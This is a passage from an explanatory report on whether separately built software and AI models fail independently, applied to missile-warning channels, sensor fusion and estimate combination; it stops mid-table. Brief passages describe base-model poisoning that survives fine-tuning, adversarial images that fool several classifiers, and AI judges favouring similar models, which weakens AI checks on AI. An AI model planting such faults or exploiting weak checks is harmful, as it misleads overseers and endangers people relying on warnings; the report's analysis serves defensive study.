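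The z value of 29.2 is far too high to be explained by chance, though it is much lower than in 1986. It is lower partly because one program failed on 10,469 inputs. A program that fails so often will sometimes fail alongside others by chance, and this one accounts for about three-quarters of the 115 expected joint failures. Within each language, the excess over chance was much larger. If their failures had been independent, the 13 Pascal versions would have failed together on about three inputs, but they did so on 419. The count was also 419 for Python and for Rust, which suggests that the same inputs caused joint failures in all three languages. Shape of Code gives slightly different counts for these programs but reaches the same conclusion.

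Most of these failures came from a single mistake in geometry, which mostly affected two of the conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. But if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them, with the longest side as its diameter. These programs therefore reported that the points would not fit when they would. The acceptance test was unlikely to reveal this, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has only about an 8% chance of failing at least one of 200 random tests.

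Using different languages or agents did little to keep programs from failing on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues calculated the correlation between failures for every pair of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once. In 81 of these 146 pairs, the correlation was exactly 1, meaning both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents. The comparison leaves out the 27 programs that never failed, so it doesn't measure how often failures occur.

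Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as strong support for N-version programming. But the one bad program contributes more than half of that 387, and any two sound programs can outvote it. Voting could not remove the geometric mistake when two of the three programs shared it. The students' programs failed more often individually than those of Ron and colleagues, but a vote among three of them failed less often. This comparison is rough because the two experiments drew their random inputs differently, but it shows how a shared mistake can cancel the benefit of better programs.

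A result from one problem might not hold for others. In July 2026, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues published a much broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three prompting strategies: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and compared the rest in pairs.

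If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of the T tests for a problem, and their failures are independent, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. The measure of joint failure, Z, is the number of shared failures above this average, divided by the standard deviation expected from chance. For example, if two programs each fail three of ten tests, they should share 0.9 failures on average. If they fail the same three tests, Z is 3.

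The average Z was 2.04 on normal inputs, and about 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, Z rose to 3.39. Some of that rise may be statistical, because there were about twice as many edge-case tests and Z tends to grow with the number of tests. But the share of significantly correlated pairs also rose, to 72%. Programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault. For one problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 patterns of failure among 34 faulty programs, most of which came from the same oversimplified approach.

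They also measured how much of the benefit of independence voting delivered, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The score across all votes among three programs was 0.43. The next table compares votes among programs that shared a model, language or prompting strategy with votes among those that did not.

| What varied | Score when all three were the same | Score when they differed |
|---|---|---|
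| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, but it gave less than half the possible benefit. The result also depended on which models were paired. The best-matched pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a Z of only 0.80, while some pairs of weaker models had a Z above 2. Asking for unconventional solutions had little effect.

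Five versions scored 0.44, barely better than three. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which solved 98% of the problems for which its programs remained eligible after the basic tests. Hatton's argument therefore fails here, because one good version was at least as reliable as a mix of several.

Better models may change these numbers. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models and expected any selection of models to become outdated within months. They found that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weak ones, which is encouraging for pairing strong models from different developers. But programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

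### What carries over to warning software

All the versions in these experiments received identical inputs and did the same job. The closest equivalent in missile warning is two ground sites, or two command posts, that process the same satellite data with separately written software. An infrared channel and a radar channel start with different measurements, so most of their code does different work. The correlations from the experiments therefore can't be used as estimates for a satellite and a radar. Shared mistakes between these two channels are more likely in the later stages, where both convert coordinates, match times, fit a trajectory and predict where a missile will land.

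The mechanism carries over even to a warning system that runs no AI. Ron and colleagues tested ordinary Pascal, Python and Rust programs that language models had written beforehand, and the models' shared mistake stayed in the code. Space Systems Command's data and AI officer has suggested using AI to write code in this way.

Two contractors, one working on infrared tracks and one on radar tracks, might ask the same coding model for a routine that predicts impact points. If the routine gives wrong results for trajectories near the North Pole, both channels could predict the wrong impact point for an incoming missile and dismiss it. Nobody has reported such a case in warning software, and using different coding models would make it less likely. But the geometric mistake in the June study appeared across different agents and languages, so using different tools would not rule it out.

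A shared specification can cause joint failures no matter which models or people write the code. In a nuclear-reactor experiment that Bishop reviews, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote three versions of a protection system. When the researchers tested the versions against each other, every fault they found came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Two of the seven faults appeared in two versions. In another reactor experiment, only 12 of the 104 original faults came from the specification, but these made up 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

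Knight and Leveson thought their requirements had not caused the failures, because an earlier project had already removed the ambiguities. Ron and colleagues still found one in this well-tested document 40 years later. The document does not specify which of two equivalent ways of measuring an angle to use, which matters because they can give different answers after rounding. Ron and colleagues go too far when they attribute most of the failures to the specification, since the circle mistake is an error of geometry.

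Experiments like these also cannot detect some errors in a specification. The researchers judged each program against a reference program that followed the same requirements. If the requirements had described a threat wrongly, a program that followed them would have counted as correct. In missile warning, the requirements might omit unusually low trajectories. Programs from different contractors could then all pass their tests, agree with one another and miss the same attack.

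Formal notation, which states requirements with mathematical precision, reduced omissions and ambiguities in the experiments Bishop reviewed. It cannot correct a mistaken belief about how an enemy missile flies. A second specification could help correct such a mistake if different people wrote it from different evidence. In one early experiment, the same person wrote all three specifications, though each used a different notation. Bishop also warns that separate specifications may not require the same thing, in which case two programs that each meet their own specification could disagree about a real missile.

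## How often separately built AI models make the same mistakes

In the experiments on coding agents, AI wrote ordinary programs that then ran without it. If a warning channel used a learned classifier, the trained model itself would judge whether a track was a missile. Nobody has published a measurement of how often two such classifiers err together, but researchers have measured shared errors among language models and among image classifiers. Their results give some idea of how much independence a buyer gains from a different developer, a different design or different training data.

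### The same wrong answer

Shared errors are easy to count on a multiple-choice exam: when two models both get a question wrong, we can check whether they picked the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens on two public leaderboards, which rank models by their answers to a common set of questions.

The first leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The second leaderboard had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options. Two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Every pair on the first leaderboard matched more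 often than chance, and so did 97.5% of pairs on the second.

A few pairs of models gave almost identical wrong answers. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two, though a test of model ancestry might find one. Anyone using one model to check the other would have learned almost nothing from their agreement.

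Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because exam writers deliberately include tempting wrong options. Two strangers who took the same exam would also pick the same wrong answers more often than chance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, even though some are closer to the right one than others. The format of the exam can also add a little agreement. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) compared 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, although this result depended on one small model.

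The measure is also less useful for a yes-or-no decision. If the only answers are "attack" and "no attack", two channels that are both wrong must agree, so the figure would always be 100%. The important figure for such a decision is how often both channels are wrong at once. The exam results are more relevant to judgements with more than two possible answers, such as which type of missile a crew is tracking.

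### Better models make more similar mistakes

Kim and colleagues then looked for features that made a pair of models more likely to match, using regression to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed. The last row of the table adds up their terms for each model's accuracy and for the two accuracies together.

| Feature of the pair | Change in same-wrong-answer rate, first leaderboard | Second leaderboard |
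|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On the second leaderboard, two accurate models from rival companies therefore shared more wrong answers than two average models from the same company.

Someone who wants two good channels will naturally choose the two most accurate models, which are also the most likely to make the same mistakes. But more accurate models make fewer mistakes overall, so they may still be wrong together less often than less accurate models.

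Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a finer measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To get the observed agreement on a question, Goel and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. They then average over all questions. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and every question has k options, then

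chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and give definite answers. By chance they would agree on about 65% of questions. If they agree on 85%, their CAPA is about 0.57. A CAPA of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 is the maximum.

When there are only two options and each model gives a definite answer, CAPA reduces to an older measure, *error consistency*. If the two models also have the same error rate, error consistency equals r, the error correlation in the earlier formulas. Some of these results can therefore be used directly to calculate the probability of joint false alarms.

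Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers, so that similarities between models from the same developer would not distort the result. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, but they did not establish why. Their preliminary checks suggested that hard questions explain little of the trend and that it is stronger in models with extra training to follow instructions. They thought that using a different architecture might not be enough to restore diversity.

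Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' free-text answers. The markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A developer who used one AI model to check another's missile classifications might therefore miss errors that the checker would also have made.

### Results from 2026

The trend has continued in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two responses was better. With only two options, any two judges that get a question wrong have made the same error. The table shows their results for 400 pairs of responses. The last two columns come from applying the earlier formula, p² + r·p(1 − p), to the average error rate in each group.

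| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation r | Two judges wrong together, if independent | Two judges wrong together, at the measured r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 11.6% | 16% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.7% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 0.6% | 4.8% |

The strongest judges were wrong together least often, but their advantage was much smaller than it would have been if the judges' errors were independent. Between the first and last rows, individual errors fell by a factor of about four. Joint errors fell by a factor of only about three, compared with 18 for independent judges. When one of the three strongest judges erred, there was roughly a 60% chance that a second had erred too. Hossain and colleagues report that these judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

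Mistakes in the answer key might explain part of this. When the key is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to have made the same error, and the more accurate the judges are, the larger the share of their apparent errors that arises this way. If judges erred independently on 6% of pairs and the key were wrong on 2%, their errors would appear to have a correlation of about 0.2. The key would have to be wrong on about 5% of pairs to produce all of the observed 0.56, and those mistakes would account for more than half of the judges' apparent errors. Hossain and colleagues tested random mistakes in the key and found little change, but they used weaker judges, which make so many errors of their own that a few bad labels have little effect.

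Using language models from different companies does little to reduce the overlap in their errors. Leading judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Gemini models, which all come from Google. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found slightly lower correlations across companies than within them, at 0.46 against 0.53 on an easier set of questions and 0.38 against 0.40 on a harder one. Changing developer may help more with military classifiers, whose developers do not all train on the same public text.

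Larger groups of models do not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a test published in October 2026, reports that models which missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlated errors in forecasting too, with an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models that predicted future events.

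Figures for pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen gave 67 models from 21 developers a set of 330 mathematics problems and found that all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between every pair predicted only 2.3%. Chen also proved that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more models all fail together, which supports Eckhardt and Lee's doubts about relying on a single coefficient. The 5.2% rate rests on only 17 problems, so its 95% confidence interval is wide (3.0% to 8.1%), and a few faulty answer keys could change the conclusion. But the proof does not depend on the exact rate, so it still applies to a warning system that compares three or more channels.

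### What makes models err together

Comparing finished AI models cannot separate the causes of their shared mistakes, because the models differ in many ways at once. Experiments on image classifiers separate these causes better. They are also closer to sensor processing, since an image classifier turns measurements of light into a label.

Giving two models different architectures does surprisingly little to make their errors differ. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared sixteen classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifiers' errors were more alike than those of different people. The highest error consistency, 0.793, was between two classifiers that differed in design family and number of layers. If false alarms in two warning channels had a correlation anywhere near that, a second alarm would add almost no evidence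 of a real attack.

Changing the training data tends to make models' errors less alike than changing the architecture does. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) trained the same architecture on ordinary photographs and on a version of the collection with altered textures. The two classifiers' errors were less similar than those of two different architectures trained on the same photographs. The suggested explanation is that training data contain shortcuts, incidental features that predict the right label, and that any sufficiently flexible model will find the same ones. If most photographs of cows show grass, for example, a classifier may learn to look for grass.

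*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared the errors of 82 models. The main comparison included only models with an accuracy between 74% and 78%, so that differences in skill would not confuse the result. Errors were most alike when two models differed only in their random starting weights. They became less alike as the models differed in training settings, then architecture, then training objective (the goal that training rewards), and finally data. The pairs whose errors were least alike tended to differ in both objective and data. One model was better at recognising man-made objects and another at recognising nature, probably because their developers had collected the training images differently.

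Relabelling the same images may not count as using different data in this sense. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), classifiers trained on the same images with labels from different groups of people still made similar judgments. By analogy, having a second team of analysts relabel the same recorded launches might correct some individual mistakes without making the resulting classifiers much more independent.

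Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested shared data more directly in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They studied *algorithmic monoculture*, a term Kleinberg and Raghavan had used for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, and extended it to systems that share only some parts, such as training data. One concern was that every employer might reject the same job applicant because they all use similar software.

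They trained models for two or three related tasks, such as predicting whether a person had a job and whether that person had health insurance. In one version, all the models learned from records of the same people, while in the other, each model learned from different people drawn at random from the same population. They then divided the rate at which all the models failed on the same person by the rate expected if the models' errors were independent. This ratio, another way to express the joint error rate, would be about 11 in the earlier worked example with an error rate of 0.001 and r of 0.01.

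Models trained on the same records usually failed together more often than models trained on separate records. Individual error rates were nearly identical in the two groups, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed the difference. The difference in joint failures shrank as the training sets grew, because two large random samples from one population contain much the same information. Training models on separate samples from one source therefore protects less against shared errors than training them on data from separate sources.

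### What descendants inherit from a base model

Kim and colleagues' data contain a likely case of errors passing from one model to another built from it. When both were wrong, a Meta model that can read images gave the same wrong answer as a related text-only model 97% of the time. The image-reading model appears to have been the text-only model with image input added and most of the old mistakes left in place.

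Bommasani and colleagues expected a shared base model to increase joint failures, but their results were mixed. For images, they built classifiers to detect earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some classifiers learned from these photographs alone, while others started from CLIP, a base model trained on a much larger collection of images and captions. The classifiers without a base model failed together the most. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that these classifiers had all picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, which CLIP's broader training helped the others avoid.

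The method of adaptation also mattered. In both the image and the text experiments, leaving the base model unchanged and training only a small final layer led to more joint failures than fine-tuning all of the weights. For text, though, a third method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged led to about as few joint failures as full fine-tuning, so the number of weights that models share is a poor guide to how often they fail together.

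A ban on shared base models could make shared mistakes more common in missile warning, because the field has so little data. Two classifiers trained from scratch on the same few hundred launches might share more mistakes than two built from one base model that was trained on much broader data. This extrapolates from results on celebrity photographs and assumes that the base model has no serious fault.

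Such faults can be deliberate. Security researchers have shown in general terms that someone who corrupts training data can plant a fault in a model, and that a fault planted in a base model can survive fine-tuning and appear in models built from it. They have also found that an image altered to deceive one classifier often deceives others, even ones the attacker has never had access to, because models that learn the same features from the same data have the same weak points.

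In missile warning, this kind of deception would be most dangerous to channels that process the same measurements, such as two ground sites that use separate classifiers on one satellite's data. An image altered to confuse an infrared classifier has no effect on a radar. To deceive both sensors, an opponent would need an object or launch that produces both a misleading heat signature and a misleading radar echo, which is harder. An opponent who corrupted a base model or data set shared by both classifiers could avoid that difficulty, because the fault would already be in both.

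### From photographs to missile signatures

Recorded launches are likely to be scarce, and many come from the same few test ranges. If most of the recorded launches of a certain missile come from one range, an infrared classifier could learn to recognise the terrain around the range instead of the missile, and a radar classifier could learn the direction the missiles usually come from. Both might do well in tests but fail when the missile is launched from somewhere else.

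Developers can fill the gaps with simulation. There appears to be no public description of how contractors make training sets for missile warning, so the following steps are inference.

A simulator must start with a description of the missile, including its size, its motor's thrust and burn time, and its flight path. One mistake in that description can cause errors in both classifiers. If the burn time is wrong, the simulated plume goes out at the wrong moment and the simulated missile reaches the wrong speed. The experiments on images suggest that a different architecture would do little to correct this.

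Omissions from the simulator can do as much damage as mistakes in it. Suppose it includes rockets that climb and spent stages that tumble back to Earth, and a country then begins to test a rocket whose first stage restarts its engine on the way down and lands. The infrared classifier reports a launch because every bright new plume in its training data came from a missile launch. The radar classifier reports a warhead because it has learned that harmless stages tumble and warheads descend steadily. Both sensors have measured the stage correctly, but both reports are false because nobody had thought to simulate a returning stage.

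In the earlier example, each channel gave a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, the prior odds of attack were one in a million, and two independent alarms implied a 49% chance of attack. Now suppose that one harmless event in 100,000 is a returning stage, and that each classifier mistakes these stages for an attack 90% of the time. A system that classifies 10,000 events a year would encounter one about every ten years. The joint false-alarm rate rises from one in a million to about nine in a million, and two alarms then imply only about a 10% chance of attack.

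Each channel's own false-alarm rate has risen by less than 1%, which no ordinary test would detect. The crew might still recognise the event, especially if the other country had announced the launch. But the software would have shown them confirmation by two physical methods, which they were trained to trust.

### What does not carry over

The errors of an infrared classifier and a radar classifier are probably less correlated than those measured in language models. Language models taking an exam all read the same words, so a misleading phrase can mislead them all. The image classifiers also received the same photographs. None of these experiments gave two models different physical measurements of the same event, as dual phenomenology requires.

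The experiments more closely match channels that share an input. Two classifiers that process one satellite's data at separate sites resemble the image classifiers, and language models that summarise the same reports for analysts at different command posts resemble the models in the exams. In those cases, a correlation of 0.2 or more, far above the 0.01 in the earlier worked examples, would not be surprising.

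Error rates also differ. The models in these studies were often wrong on 8% to 40% of questions, while a useful warning channel may have to be wrong far less often. We can't infer the correlation among rare errors from a correlation measured among common ones. The correlation among rare errors could be lower if they were mostly random noise, or higher if they came mostly from events no developer had anticipated.

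### Choosing and training models that err differently

When two models check each other, a weaker partner can be the better choice. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, six leading judges were wrong on 11% of pairs on average, and five weaker ones on 34%. The correlation between errors was 0.44 for two leading judges and 0.07 for a leading judge and a weaker one. These averages imply that two leading judges were wrong together on about 5.5% of pairs, compared with about 4.8% for a leading judge and a weaker one.

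The drawback is that the mixed pair would disagree on about 35% of cases, compared with 11% for two leading judges. If a warning requires both channels to report an attack, the system misses a real attack whenever they disagree about it. An old, less accurate classifier might therefore be worth keeping as a check on a new one's alarms, but not as a sensor whose failure to report could cancel them.

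Two image classifiers of similar accuracy can make fewer errors together if they were trained differently. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined a standard model, which was right 76.5% of the time, with one trained on different data and with a different objective, which was right 75.5% of the time. The combination was right 83.4% of the time, making about 30% fewer errors than the standard model alone.

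Models might also be paired by measuring how different they are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed the answers of two models together, as a computer compresses a file. If the combined file is small, the answers share a lot of structure. Across 38 models, the most different pairs had a shared-failure score of 0.086 on ten separate exams, compared with 0.167 for the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the answers barely predicted shared failure. The relationship between structural difference and shared failure was fairly weak, however, and the study did not show that making two models' answers more different would make their failures more independent.

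The easiest way to try to get models that make different mistakes is to train the same model several times with different random numbers, known as seeds, but this does not seem to help much. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that models that differed only in their seeds had the most similar errors. Hossain and colleagues trained two judge models that differed only in their seeds. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

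In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) analyze theoretically when a developer with one data set can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same input. Retraining may correct a failure that results from random choices made during training, but every run is likely to fail if the data contain nothing that would teach any model the right answer.

For failures of the first kind, they prove that new runs help if the learning method is *replicable*, meaning it nearly always produces the same model from two different samples of data when the seed is the same. Because the sample hardly affects the result, the seed must largely determine whether the model fails on a particular input, so each new seed gives a nearly independent chance of success. The probability that every run fails then shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. The guarantee is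 useful only for inputs that a single run usually gets right, and confusing events may well not be among them.

Failures of the second kind require more data. Cohen and colleagues consider a rare group that makes up a fraction p of all cases. A random sample of n cases has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of containing no member of the group. For the returning rocket stage, at one event in 100,000, ten years of recordings would contain 100,000 events and still have about a 37% chance of including no example. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 46 years.

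Developers can also give each model its own independent sample. Cohen and colleagues consider replicable methods useful here only to developers who need them anyway. They say splitting the data can be the right choice for others, who just want fewer joint failures on average. If each model has a 20% chance of failing on an input, three models trained this way would all fail on it only 0.8% of the time. But dividing a small collection of launches among three models gives each less to learn from, which makes each less accurate.

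Simulated data are plentiful enough to divide between models, but the calculation assumes that samples come from the real world. Even large data sets share the same assumptions if they come from the same simulator. Separate simulators would be better if different people built them from different intelligence. For some foreign missiles, there may be only one source of intelligence, so both simulators would have to rely on it.

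## How combining sensor data can remove the second opinion

Two classifiers that err on different events protect a warning system only if a person or a rule compares their answers. Many modern systems use *fusion*, which combines the sensors' data into a single output before any such comparison. Fusion often finds more targets than either sensor does alone, but it may leave a commander with only one judgement instead of two.

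### Three ways to combine an infrared sensor and a radar

The table follows the data from the sensors to the commander in three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Path of the data | What the commander can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts | Infrared data → infrared verdict; radar data → radar verdict; people compare the two | Both verdicts, and any disagreement between them |
| Added scores | Infrared data → infrared score; radar data → radar score; a rule adds the scores → one verdict | One verdict, plus the two scores if the display includes them |
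| Joint model | Infrared data and radar data → one trained model → one verdict | One verdict; no separate judgement exists unless designers add one |

*Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (2025), a paper on defence against drones, gives the usual technical names. In *decision-level* fusion, each system makes its own preliminary identification before the results are combined, as happens with separate verdicts and added scores. A joint model may use *feature-level* fusion, which combines measurements extracted from the data, such as how fast a plume brightens. Or it may use *data-level* fusion, which combines the raw data and so preserves the most information but also lets in the most noise.

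When scores are added, the computer already holds a score for each sensor, so showing both to the commander takes almost no extra work. A joint model instead mixes the sensors' data before it produces a score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Aligned Contribution Routing for Robust Optical–SAR Object Detection*, studied models that combine photographs with radar images. They define a boundary at the first learned step that mixes values from the two sensors. An engineer can identify which numbers came from the radar before this boundary, but afterwards no fixed part of the model's internal data belongs to either sensor. Designers who want a radar-only judgement must therefore copy the radar data before the boundary and send it to a separate classifier.

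Some designs already contain a separate classifier for each sensor type. In *Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV Classification Based on Feature Maps* (2024), separate networks detect and classify possible drones in thermal, optical and radar data, and a further network then fuses the features. A display could show the three separate results next to the fused one.

Keeping sensor data separate until late in the process also has a practical benefit. De Zan, Tavaris and colleagues (2026) found in *Early versus Late RGB–Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection* that combining the outputs of two detectors is useful when the sensors or their frames are misaligned. A satellite and a ground radar observe a missile from very different positions, and often at different times.

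### Adding scores

Suppose each sensor's software gives an event a score, which is positive if the data point towards an attack and negative if they point away from one. The system raises an alarm when the sum of the scores exceeds 6. If the infrared score is +9 and the radar score is −1, the sum is 8, so the system raises an alarm even though the radar data point slightly away from an attack. It would not raise one if it required both scores to be positive.

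Adding scores is correct if each score is the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio and the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, because adding the scores then multiplies the ratios, as Bayes' rule requires. A score of +9 then means that the infrared data are about 8,100 times more probable in an attack than otherwise, and the total of 8 multiplies the odds of attack by about 3,000. The resulting probability of attack is still only 0.3% if the prior odds were one in a million, but about 75% if they were one in 1,000.

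The +9 may be wrong. A trained classifier can give an extreme score to an event unlike anything in its training data, and a simple sum doesn't limit how much one sensor contributes. If designers capped each sensor's contribution at +5, the total in this example would be 4 and there would be no alarm. No single sensor could reach 6 by itself, which would restore part of the two-sensor requirement, but the system would miss a real missile that only one sensor detected.

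The rule for combining sensor data also has to handle a sensor that reports nothing. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) describes a drone detector that treats a missing detection from one camera as no evidence either way. The missing detection makes the system less certain but cannot cancel a detection by the other camera. This is sensible for finding drones, but in missile warning it would let one sensor produce a fused alarm, so a commander could not assume that the alarm met the requirement for two detections.

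Some rules for combining evidence can produce an answer that both sensors rated unlikely. *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (2024) uses an example that Zadeh published in 1979. In a missile-warning version of it, the infrared software assigns 99% to a missile and 1% to a meteor, while the radar software assigns 99% to a satellite and 1% to a meteor. Dempster's rule, a standard method, discards the contradictory answers and gives the meteor 100%, because it is the only answer to which both programs assigned any weight.

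The 2024 paper proposes a rule that turns such a conflict into uncertainty. Suttorp and colleagues used the rule in their drone detector, but their two cameras almost never gave conflicting readings, so the results were nearly the same as with plain averaging. The rule still needs a test on sensors that give conflicting readings with high confidence.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Fusion also combines measurements, such as estimates of where a missile will land. Engineers describe the expected error of a measurement by its *variance*, the average squared error when the estimate is not systematically off. Suppose two channels each estimate the impact point along a line with a variance of 4 square kilometres, which corresponds to a typical error of 2 km. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

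variance of the average = (4 + 4 + 2 × ρ × 4) / 4

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the combined estimate has a variance of 2. At a correlation of 0.8 the variance is 3.6, so the second estimate adds little. A system that assumes independence reports 2 in both cases. When the correlation is actually 0.8, its stated 95% range would contain the true impact point only about 86% of the time.

More channels make the overconfidence worse. With ten such estimates, the true variance of the average is still 3.28, but the system reports 0.4.

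According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), measurements can become correlated when they are subject to the same random disturbances, rely on the same map or earlier estimate, or already include one another's data. For example, a radar track that starts from a satellite's estimate of the missile's position would already include the satellite's data.

Errors can also build up when two systems exchange processed results. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two systems that take turns sending each other their estimates, each treating what it receives as new evidence. If both start with independent estimates of variance 4, the system that receives the third message reports a variance of 0.8. Its true variance is 2.08, and the original measurements could never support a value below 2. Two command posts that exchanged fused estimates could become more and more certain in this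 way without new sensor data.

Julier and Uhlmann proposed a cautious remedy in 1997, called *covariance intersection*. It combines two estimates, x₁ and x₂, with variances P₁ and P₂, as follows:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × [ω·x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)·x₂/P₂]

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the system usually sets it to minimize the combined variance P. For positions in two or three dimensions, the variances become matrices and the divisions become matrix inverses. Because the two weights, ω and 1 − ω, add up to 1, the method never counts both estimates at full weight.

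If both variances are 4, the method gives 4 whatever the weight. This is slightly too cautious when the errors have a correlation of 0.8, since the true variance of the average is then 3.6. When the errors are independent, the true variance is 2, half what the method gives. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) works through a similar case and attributes the lost precision to not knowing the correlation, which is a reason to measure it.

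The added uncertainty is easier to accept when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose one has a variance of 1 from north to south and 9 from east to west, and the other has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions, compared with 0.9 if the system could safely assume that the sensors' errors were independent. That is still far below the variance of 9 that each sensor has in its weaker direction. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no other method gives a tighter guaranteed bound for two estimates when their correlation is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, covariance intersection may not give the tightest bound.

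Covariance intersection assumes that each sensor's stated variance is large enough to cover its actual error. It offers no protection if a faulty simulation has caused both channels to report wrong estimates with variances that are too small. It also does not determine whether the tracked object is a missile.

### When one sensor directs another

Even sensors that report separately can lose some of their independence through *cueing*, in which one sensor's report changes where or how intensively another searches. For example, after a satellite detects a plume, a radar might spend more time on the part of the sky where the missile should appear and accept weaker echoes there. This helps the radar find a faint target but also makes a false confirmation more likely.

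In the earlier example, each channel had a false-alarm probability of 0.001, and two independent alarms implied a 49% chance of attack. Suppose that accepting weaker echoes raises the radar's false-alarm probability to 0.02 whenever a satellite has cued it. A radar alarm then multiplies the odds of attack by about 50 instead of 990, and the probability of attack after both alarms is about 5%. A commander who did not know that the radar had lowered its threshold would overestimate that probability about tenfold.

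Software for tracking animals does something similar. Markoff, Praschl and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Is Not Enough*, used thermal and visible cameras on drones to count red deer. Their software needed a detection with a confidence of at least 0.2 to start a track, but it accepted detections with a confidence of only 0.01 near the predicted position of an animal it was already following. The lower threshold is reasonable for filling gaps in a track, but such weak detections should not count as fresh evidence that the animal exists.

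Cueing can also cause missed attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that false radar signals hardly affected the object detectors it tested, which used radar data only where the camera had proposed an object. This also means that the radar could not reveal an object the camera had missed. A warning radar that searched only where satellites directed it would have the same blind spot. A radar that always spent part of its time on uncued searches would avoid this problem, but the cueing rules of real warning radars do not appear to be public.

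### How trained models come to depend on one sensor

Training determines how much each sensor counts in a joint model. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (2019) showed that standard training does not guarantee that such a model will withstand noise in a single source. Newer experiments show how large the effect of such noise can be, though most pair infrared with visible-light cameras rather than with radar, and all are far removed from missile warning.

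Yang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *On Modality Incomplete Infrared-Visible Object Detection*, withheld one sensor's images from detectors built to use both infrared and visible images. The table gives mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it makes false detections.

| Images | Detector | Infrared only | Visible only |
|---|---|---|---|
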